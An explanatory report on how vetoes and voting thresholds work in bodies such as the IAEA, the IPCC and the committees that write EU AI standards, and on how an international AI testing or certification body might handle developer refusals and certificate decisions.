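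The suspected country also has a de facto veto, because the inspectors cannot force their way in even though the convention obliges the country to provide access. The country may legally protect sensitive installations and propose alternatives to full access. However, the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so every member would learn of a refusal.

The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States were among those that had not done so when PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) appeared. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so any of the 44 can block them by refusing to ratify. But the treaty's organisation already runs monitoring stations and shares their data, so a refusal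 does not stop other countries from detecting an explosion.

### How the nuclear agency separates its tasks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for decades. Most countries have a safeguards agreement with it, under which inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors and the director-general report the facts, and the 35-country Board of Governors decides whether they amount to non-compliance. That decision needs more yes votes than no votes, and no member can veto it. Enforcement is up to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

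In 2025 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. On 12 June the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), also says the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

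Nineteen members of the IAEA Board voted for the resolution on Iran's non-compliance and 11 abstained. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China and Russia could have vetoed a Security Council resolution with the same wording, but they had no veto on the Board and were outvoted.

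How the Board counts abstentions also mattered. A test-ban inspection needs yes votes from about 59 per cent of the Council's members. On the IAEA Board, that share would be 21 members, so the finding would have fallen two votes short.

The Board did not immediately report Iran to the Security Council and said it would address the timing later. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025) noted that rumours of an attack were already circulating, so this sequence does not show that the vote caused it.

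The Board adopted three more resolutions on Iran over the next 15 months.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Urged Iran to apply safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance |
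| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Asked Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council |

Support for the resolutions on Iran grew slightly while inspectors' access got worse. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes of June 2025. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections there after the November resolution. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the resolution adopted the following June, stresses that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, though in practice Iran had largely done so.

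According to Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency estimated before the strikes that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a bomb. The agency has been unable to establish what happened to that uranium. Iran's ambassador says the strikes have made safe access impossible. President Masoud Pezeshkian says Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests Iran is also using access as leverage.

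The referral of September 2026 was the first in 20 years. After the previous one, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not comply. This time, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely because China and Russia oppose the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". The US ambassador to the agency argued that it was still necessary to show that safeguards obligations are not optional.

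The earlier sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025. When the Security Council suspended them as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, it provided that they would return after a complaint unless it voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Both countries disputed that the procedure was valid.

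### Approving climate science line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses existing research and does not inspect countries. Its 195 member governments have much less control over its full reports than over the summaries.

Hundreds of experts write the chapters of each report, and a smaller group of them drafts a summary for policymakers. Governments then meet with the authors and approve each line of the summary by consensus. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without rewriting them, and the authors can reject changes to the summary that contradict the chapters.

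The IPCC's principles do not give any single government a formal veto over a report. If members cannot reach consensus on the text, the principles call for differing views to be explained and, on request, recorded. But governments and authors usually keep looking for wording everyone can accept, so a persistent objector can often get a sentence changed or removed.

dpa's *Klimawandel* (2026) notes that all governments recognise approved findings as a factual basis. A government that approved a sentence about rising sea levels cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate conference.

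In a 2016 article in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries. They found that government review and approval usually lengthened summaries, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. In one summary they followed through the whole process, most revisions came before the approval meeting, when authors responded to written comments. Those revisions focused on clarity and scientific rigour, while changes at the meeting put more emphasis on policy relevance, examples and nuances of expert judgement.

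Mach and colleagues also found exceptions. The summaries became shorter on politically sensitive points where governments could not agree. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income level, which some feared would affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. The objectors kept these figures out of the summary but not out of the full report.

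Line-by-line approval therefore doesn't simply reduce a summary to its least controversial sentences. But a longer text may still be weaker if governments have added qualifications. Like sponsors in the Security Council, authors may also have left out of the first draft whatever they expected governments to reject.

Governments also influence the chapters before they are written, by approving the outlines. IPCC vice-chair Diána Ürge-Vorsatz says that when delegates agreed the outlines for the current reports in Hangzhou in early 2025, they challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents. *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (Portfolio, 2025) reports her account. Authors can still discuss these subjects, but the outline affects which questions they have to answer.

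### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Since 2024 the IPCC's members have been unable to agree on when to publish the three main reports of its seventh assessment, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. In January 2024 they decided to deliver the reports in 2028 or 2029 but left the exact dates for later, according to Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*.

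The dates matter because the countries in the Paris Agreement review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, and the next one ends at the UN climate conference in November 2028. Many rich countries and climate-vulnerable developing countries want all three reports before then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want to publish the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change in 2029, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time*.

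Those who want more time argue that a rushed report would leave out scientists with fewer resources. Reuters's *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) explains that some of these scientists struggle to publish research before the deadline or to take time off for unpaid IPCC work. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, said a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". The least developed countries would presumably benefit from better representation, but they called the delay a betrayal because they need the reports to plan their response to climate change.

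Some governments may also want to keep the reports out of the stocktake to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Several countries that favour 2029 produce a lot of oil, gas or coal, but that motive cannot explain every objection, since Kenya's concern was about participation.

Members meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the discussion to four timetables, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would complete all three reports by September or October 2028. A third would delay the report on limiting climate change until February 2029. The slowest would publish the impacts report in April 2029 and the report on limiting climate change in July 2029.

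The slowest timetable is only ten months behind the fastest, but the stocktake falls within those ten months, and the next one is due in 2033. Publishing in 2028 would not fully solve the problem, because the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and under all four timetables only the physical science report would be ready by then.

Members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on a timetable for their next three reports, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. They had not agreed on a budget either. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that Skea had warned that all three reports could be ready in 2028 only if members settled the timetable by the end of 2026.

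The talks resumed online in December. Early on the 4th, members agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said the IPCC could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions".

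Members may have settled only the budget because without it the IPCC could not have continued its planned work in 2027, including work that both sides wanted. Authors could keep writing without an agreed timetable, but each meeting that ended without one made publication in 2028 less likely. If Skea's warning was correct, the countries that wanted to wait until 2029 have largely succeeded without persuading the others.

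The IPCC's principles allow a vote on procedural questions if consensus fails. Members could perhaps have treated the timetable as procedural, but they have preferred to keep talking. In March 2026 Skea said "we use our best endeavours to achieve consensus", according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*. A majority that imposed a timetable would still need the other governments to approve the summaries.

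### Four points at which a veto can apply

A veto can block the start of an inquiry, a finding, its publication or its consequences. These bodies have different rules at each stage.

| Body | Starting | Finding | Publication | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, challenge inspections | Automatic unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | 28 of 41 must vote yes | Report goes to all members | Council or conference of all members |
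| Test-ban organisation, once the treaty is in force | 30 of 51 Council members must vote yes | 34 of 51 must vote yes | Report goes to all members | Conference of all members; can refer the case to the UN |
| IAEA | Under each country's safeguards agreement | Majority of the Board's yes and no votes | Board can release reports to the public | Security Council, with five formal vetoes |
| IPCC | Consensus on outlines | Authors control chapters; consensus on summaries | Consensus on the timetable | Each government decides for itself |

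A veto limits what others can learn the most when it stops an inquiry from starting, because there is then no evidence on which to base a finding. If the veto applies only to the finding, members can still use the evidence already collected. In the OPCW, for example, if 14 Council members did not vote yes, the Council could not formally conclude that a country broke the convention, but every member would already have the inspectors' report and could draw its own conclusion.

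The power to stop publication matters most when people outside the body need the information. Under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, reports go to member governments and are not automatically made public. The IAEA Board decided in June 2025 to release its resolution and the director-general's reports on Iran. The IPCC dispute shows that delaying a report can be almost as effective as suppressing it if governments have to make a decision by a certain date.

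If a state vetoes the consequences of a finding, the finding still stands, and governments can respond on their own. This veto may also make states more willing to accept inspections and findings they can't block. Russia and China sit on an IAEA Board that can outvote them, perhaps partly because they can still veto sanctions in the Security Council. If so, removing vetoes from every stage could leave a body with fewer members or inspectors with less power.

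Inspectors can lose access even when their findings carry no penalties, as Iran's response to the IAEA Board's November 2025 resolution suggests. The Board could outvote Iran's supporters, but it could not get inspectors into the bombed sites. Even if no member can legally stop an inspection, inspectors still need the cooperation of the country that controls the site.

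## How do the bodies that write AI standards decide?

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write theirs in one called JTC 21. The ITU and the IEEE also publish AI standards. Most AI standards are voluntary, but some of JTC 21's help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A dispute in JTC 21 can therefore affect how the law works.

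| Body | Members | AI standards | What defeats a standard at final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies from around the world | 44 published, 48 in development | No votes from more than a third of participating members voting, or more than a quarter of all voters |
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies from 34 countries | 18 published, 35 in development | No votes from more than 45 per cent of voters, or from countries with more than 35 per cent of the voters' population |
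| ITU | 194 states, with companies as sector members | Include several on machine learning in telecommunications networks | Opposition from one state or two, depending on the procedure |
| IEEE | People and organisations that join a balloting group | Include a series on ethics and transparency | More than a quarter of the yes and no votes |

The output figures for July 2026 come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. SC 42's subjects range from basic terminology to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

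Luxembourg's national committee on AI has 28 delegates and follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. In an SC 42 ballot, Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. In JTC 21, each country also has one vote, but a second test weights votes by population, and Luxembourg has about 0.1 per cent of the 34 countries' population.

The two committees develop some standards together. SC 42 leads the work on a standard for AI system logs, which may support part of the AI Act's rules on record-keeping, so countries outside Europe have a say in a text that could help companies comply with EU law. JTC 21 decided to write its own quality management standard, EN 18286. SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does not cover everything the Act requires, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

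### Why the European standards were late

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, if a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can show compliance in other ways, but it must then interpret the Act's general wording itself. For some biometric systems, a company that follows the standards may also assess its own product instead of using an outside body.

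CEN and CENELEC missed the 2025 deadline. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 was already warning of delays by April of that year. At the committee's plenary meeting that November, Commission officials attributed most of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise.

Disagreement probably contributed as well. Experts who dislike how an editor handled a comment can ask the working group to reconsider it. They made more than 400 such requests on the risk management draft, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. No single request could block the draft, but the group had to work through them all.

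The Commission's request also slowed the work by design, because it required CEN and CENELEC to involve a suitable range of interested groups. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November plenary, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses.

### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC supervise JTC 21. On 30 September 2025, they put off new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. At a meeting from 14 to 16 October, they took two further steps:

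- They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- They allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a final vote if it passed the public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment on a draft.

In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards said they wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. They called the acceleration package exceptional and temporary, and said it balanced timely delivery against inclusiveness and consensus. The working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The boards also said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and other interests in European standardisation.

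Some experts in JTC 21's working groups objected. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter mentions their concerns without giving details, and reports that the committee's chair took them into account in a plan for carrying out the decisions. The Commission supported the boards.

The measures reduced the influence of people outside the drafting group. Experts in a working group normally negotiate a text as they write it, but on six drafts most of them would now comment only after a few colleagues had finished writing. Skipping the final vote would also remove a stage at which organisations without a vote can formally state their views. ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and the environmental organisation ECOS have this right in CEN's *Formal Vote*.

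The second measure gave countries that broadly supported a draft but wanted a correction a reason to vote no. If the draft passed the enquiry and JTC 21 skipped the final vote, the standard would be published without the correction, and the committee would deal with comments only in the next version.

### How EN 18286 passed

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs under Article 17 of the Act. It was the first of the requested standards to reach the enquiry, and so the first test of the October measures.

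| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agreed unanimously on the draft |
| January 2026 | The enquiry closed, and the draft failed |
| 2–6 March 2026 | Experts were due to meet in London to discuss disputed responses to comments |
| 11 June 2026 | The final vote closed, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard that month |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC published it |
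| October 2026 | The Commission cited it in the Official Journal |

CEN and CENELEC held a final vote on the draft because it had not met the condition for skipping one. It had failed both parts of the enquiry: too few national members voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. ETUC's February 2026 newsletter reported this result and 1,288 comments. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard's entry in the catalogue of iTeh, a company that sells standards, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June.

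The later dates vary slightly between sources. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard, which became applicable on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

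Experts had accepted the draft unanimously, but many national members voted against it three months later. The results can differ because experts speak for themselves in a working group, while a national body consults other companies and organisations at home before it votes. Some countries may also have voted no to make sure JTC 21 dealt with their comments before publication, in which case a measure meant to save time by skipping a vote helped make that vote necessary.

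CEN plans to change its approval rules from early 2027. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a committee may publish directly after a successful enquiry only if it has considered all the comments and agreed no technical changes. If it makes technical changes, it must hold a four-week final vote. A country will then be able to vote yes and still have its comments considered before publication. If the committee does not choose a next step within six weeks of a successful enquiry, publication goes ahead, so a divided committee cannot hold up the text by failing to decide.

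### Who could block a standard at each step

A European standard passes if the national members in favour make up at least 55 per cent of those voting and their countries have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries that vote. Abstentions do not count. National ministers in the Council of the European Union vote under similar thresholds.

If all 34 countries vote, any 16 of them can defeat a draft. Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom can also defeat it together, because they have about 38 per cent of the combined population. If only the 27 EU countries vote, any 13 can defeat the draft, and so can Germany, France and the Netherlands together. In either case, two countries could defeat a draft only if enough others abstained.

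EN 18286 failed the test by number at the enquiry, so more than 45 per cent of the members that voted must have opposed it. If 22 had voted, for example, at least ten would have voted against. The opposition was therefore broad, and a few large countries could not have made the draft fail both tests by themselves.

| Step | Who decides | Who can stop or delay the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts in the working group | Experts can delay it with comments and requests for reconsideration |
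| Assessment before the enquiry | The Commission | The Commission can ask for changes |
| Public enquiry | National members | A blocking minority can send it back for more work |
| Final vote | National members | A blocking minority can defeat it |
| Citation | The Commission | The Commission can refuse it legal effect |

A blocking minority at the enquiry gains time and another chance to change the text, but does not necessarily stop the standard. EN 18286 passed less than five months after it failed at the enquiry. Office Open XML also failed a ballot in ISO, then was approved after a meeting on the comments.

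It is hard to tell what the opponents of EN 18286 gained. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard does not include vote totals or identify the countries that changed their minds. JTC 21's agendas and minutes are not public either, which was one of the complaints that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took to the European Ombudsman. Minutes would help show whether an objection changed a draft before the vote.

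In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's Court of Justice had supported public access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the same applied to documents about how committees write them. In November, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to address transparency in the organisations that write the standards.

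### The Commission's power to refuse a standard

The national members of CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard without the Commission's approval, but it has legal effect only if the Commission cites it. A company may still follow an uncited standard, but doing so does not create a legal presumption that its system complies. The Commission is not a member of either body and has no vote there, but it can remove much of a standard's value by declining to cite it.

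The Commission also uses this power before members vote. At the November 2025 plenary, its officials confirmed that they would assess every requested standard before the enquiry to see whether it could qualify for citation. After they reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, which it hoped to finish before Christmas. The standard was still in development in July 2026, although nothing suggests that the Commission's comments caused the whole delay.

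The drafters changed their text because the Commission would probably have refused to cite it, which resembles a hidden veto. But the Commission also gave reasons and told the drafters what to improve, so its review may have saved them from publishing a standard that companies could not use for the AI Act. The case is unusually well documented because the Commission gave its comments to a committee that reports on its work.

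### The power to write common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, technical requirements that can stand in for a missing harmonised standard. The law presumes that a system following them complies, just as it does for a cited standard. A company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission may use this power if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no standard that covers the requirements, and not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. Representatives of the EU's governments then vote on the draft specifications and can block them by qualified majority. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the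 specifications that the standard covers.

Because of this power, a group that delays a standard risks ending up with a text the Commission has written, rather than just having no standard for a while. An example with invented numbers shows when that risk should make the group give way.

Suppose a blocking minority in JTC 21 would lose 4 by accepting a draft. If it delays, it loses 2, because companies in its countries have to comply without a standard. It therefore delays. Now suppose that there is a probability *p* that the Commission responds with common specifications, which the group likes even less, so that its loss is 6. Its expected loss from delay is:

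2(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 2 + 4*p*

This is more than 4 if *p* is above 0.5. The Commission's power makes the threat to delay less attractive whenever *p* is above zero, but the threat stops being credible only if the group thinks the Commission will probably act.

There are reasons to doubt that the Commission would step in with common specifications. It says expertise is scarce, and many of the people who could write them are already in JTC 21. A committee that keeps making progress can also argue that a standard will be ready within a reasonable period, which would weaken the Commission's case for stepping in. When the standards were late in 2025, the Commission had one of the grounds it needed, but it revised its request and proposed postponing the duties, which suggests that it preferred to wait for JTC 21.

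The possibility that the Commission would write common specifications may still have influenced the technical boards. CEN and CENELEC would then lose control of the subject, so they had a reason to adopt the October measures even if common specifications were unlikely. The boards cited the urgent demand for standards and did not mention Article 41, so it is unclear how much the Commission's power under that article contributed to their decision.

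Common specifications would also threaten some opponents of a draft more than others. A group that finds the draft too strict might fear that the Commission would write an even stricter text, but a group that wants stronger protection of fundamental rights might welcome the Commission's involvement, especially because inadequate attention to those rights is one of the grounds for using Article 41. That group could then be more willing to block a weak draft.

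### What the postponement changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with fixed dates by which the rules would apply regardless. Companies that wanted the duties to begin later could then have benefited from a slow committee until those dates. A blocking minority in JTC 21 would have gained some influence over when an EU law took effect, although the Act gives national standards bodies no such power.

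The final law uses fixed dates. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that these dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The amending regulation mentions delays in preparing standards as background to the change.

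In the short term, the postponement reduces what companies lose if the standard is late, because they do not yet have to comply. If the blocking minority's loss from delay in the example falls from 2 to 0.5, its expected loss becomes 0.5 + 5.5*p*, and it would give way only if *p* were above about 0.64, compared with 0.5 before. The Commission also has less reason to write common specifications while companies do not need them, so *p* may have fallen too.

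The fixed dates should reverse this effect as they approach. Companies need time to adapt their systems after a standard appears, so the loss from delay begins to grow well before December 2027. EN 18286 covers only quality management, and in July 2026 JTC 21 was still developing the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, data quality, logging, transparency and human oversight. It had already split the last three into separate drafts so that a dispute over one need not delay the others.

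How hard companies push their national standards bodies to agree will depend partly on whether they think the new dates are final. The EU has already postponed the duties once, partly because standards were late. A company that expects another postponement loses less from delay than one that expects the deadline to hold. A company that does not want the duties may hope that late standards will persuade lawmakers to postpone them again.

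## What would a veto do in an international body that tests or certifies AI systems?

As of late 2026, no international body certifies or licenses AI systems. Several bodies share testing methods or assess the evidence on AI, but a developer or its home government can stop a test by withholding the model. A body that issued certificates would have the same problem, and would also have to decide how many members must agree to refuse or revoke a certificate.

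### The bodies that exist

| Body | What it produces | Who settles the text |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Guidance on how to test AI models | Its ten members, by agreement |
| UN scientific panel on AI | An annual report on the evidence | 40 experts |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A summary of each annual meeting | Two co-chairs |
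| International AI Safety Report | A report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI | The chair |

The network links public institutes that evaluate AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

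The network's first guidance document, completed around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to show its full capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as agreed by the institutes but gives no voting rule. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote of a "preliminary consensus" after an earlier meeting and said its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

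If one member keeps a recommendation out of the guidance, the others can still publish it themselves. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France have each written under their own names on questions the network had left open. A veto over such guidance therefore gives a member much less power than a veto over a certificate that companies need.

The UN panel's experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could not stop the appointments.

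Governments cannot rewrite the report of the UN's Independent Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and that neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue regulates anything. During the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote, which would have let just over a third of the council block it.

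How the 40 experts decide among themselves is less clear. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence.

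The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is tasked with documenting disagreements as well as consensus, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). An expert who disagrees can therefore ask the others to record the disagreement instead of holding up the text. But experts can also press for deletions during drafting. Oweke points out that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. Unless the panel publishes its drafts or procedures, outsiders cannot tell whether one member had a finding removed.

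The Global Dialogue avoids most disputes over wording because its co-chairs write the summary. In 2027, however, they must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" for AI governance. As with the autonomous weapons mandate, the wording for this task became weaker before the Assembly reached a text that nobody opposed. The United Nations (2025) draft from June 2025 provided for a resolution on AI governance, and the 17 July draft provided for negotiations on a declaration. The final text, which the Assembly adopted in August without a vote, provides only for the consultations. The drafts do not identify who wanted the changes.

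Governments can advise on the International AI Safety Report but cannot veto its content. Under the procedures for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, must seek consensus among advisers nominated by governments. If he cannot get it, he makes the final decision, including on wording, and dissenting advisers can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. For the 2026 edition, the advisers again "provided technical feedback only" (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). At the IPCC, by contrast, governments must approve every line of a summary.

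The chair's authority allows quick publication, but it also means no government has accepted the findings. A government that dislikes a sentence in the AI report can say it never agreed to that sentence.

### When the developer can refuse access

Unless a law requires access, an institute can only test a model thoroughly if the developer agrees, which gives the developer a de facto veto over the test. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it publicly, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. The network's eight other non-American members did not get access, and they could not have obtained it by voting.

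If developers can choose, published results will tend to come from the models they expected to do well. Suppose that a developer gains 2 from a clean result and loses 10 from a bad one, and that it puts the probability of a bad result at *h*. Its expected gain from the test is:

2(1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 2 − 12*h*

The developer agrees to the test only if *h* is below about 17 per cent. If the testing body names every developer that refuses, and the developer would lose 3 by being named, it agrees as long as *h* is below about 42 per cent. If the developer cannot sell the model without a test and would lose 20 by refusing, it agrees whatever the value of *h*. The body's voting rule is the same in all three cases.

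Developers get more from testing than a good result to show the public. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies have used its findings to strengthen their systems. That gives them a reason to allow private tests of models they expect to have flaws, but less reason to let the institute publish everything it finds.

A developer's home government can also withhold a model, for example by restricting exports of information about it. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system, had trouble getting technical information from military satellite systems because of US arms-export rules, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency and suggests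 that countries could eventually let its auditors run tests in their data centres, but the auditors would still need each country's permission.

In 2026, leading developers committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, and to outside auditors. An evaluator who is already inside does not have to ask for access to each new model, so testing becomes the default. A developer that wants to prevent a test then has to exclude someone it had agreed to admit, which is harder to do quietly than ignoring a request.

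Such a commitment makes it harder for the developer to stop a test from starting, but the developer's power at other stages depends on the contract. If the developer can end the arrangement, choose a different auditor or keep the report confidential, it can still block publication. It may also be free to release a model that the evaluator considers dangerous. An international body would gain little from an embedded evaluator who was not allowed to share results with it.

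### What a block leaves in place

Even with guaranteed access, an international certification body would have to make several kinds of decisions, and blocking each kind would have a different effect.

| Decision | If members agree on nothing | What one member's veto can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a test | The old test stays, or there is no test | Keep out a test that its own developers would fail |
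| Certifying a system | The system has no certificate | Keep a safe or a hazardous system off the market |
| Suspending a certificate | The certificate stays valid | Keep a hazardous system in use |
| Publishing a result | Only the members know it | Keep buyers and other governments uninformed |
| Admitting a member | The applicant stays outside | Exclude a rival, and possibly lose access to its systems |

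A veto over the adoption of a test can be the most valuable, because it affects every later certificate. A member whose developer would fail a proposed cybersecurity test can block the test and avoid having to defend the developer against a failing result. The effect of blocking a test depends on which rules apply in the meantime. If companies may not sell uncertified systems and there is no other test, no company can sell its system. If an older test remains valid, new systems can pass it even if they have dangerous capabilities that it does not measure.

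AI capabilities can change between an international committee's meetings, so the body might let experts revise the technical details while governments agree only on the general requirements. The IMO's use of tacit acceptance for technical annexes is similar. The members with the most influence over the experts would then have more influence over the tests.

Publication is easier to protect from a veto, because the body can make it automatic. For example, it could publish each result after 30 days unless a majority votes to withhold it. But details that would help someone use a model to make a weapon or break into a computer should stay secret. In its paper for the network, the Canadian institute proposes openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of such material. A member could claim that an embarrassing result is sensitive, so someone else would have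 to check the claim.

Admission matters because a new member may bring both a vote and models to test. If each member has a veto, existing members may refuse to admit a country that often disagrees with them. But if that country has major AI developers, excluding it would leave the body certifying only part of the market. Admitting it without a veto could solve the problem, if it agreed to join on those terms.

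Under a consensus rule, a single member could stop the body from certifying an AI system, but could also stop it from withdrawing a certificate it had already issued. The rule therefore favours caution before approval and protects the system afterwards.

### Five evaluators

Suppose five evaluators test a system independently, and each objects if its test raises an alarm. Each test raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the system has a serious hazard and 0.1 if it is safe.

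Five evaluators working independently might each miss 20 per cent of hazards and raise false alarms on 10 per cent of safe systems. If one objection is enough to refuse the certificate, the body misses a hazard only when all five evaluators miss it. The probability of that is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so the body catches 99.97 per cent of hazards. A safe system gets a certificate only if none of the five raises a false alarm. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the body refuses 41 per cent of safe systems.

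The next table gives the results for every possible threshold. The last two columns assume that the body tests 1,000 systems, of which 100 are hazardous.

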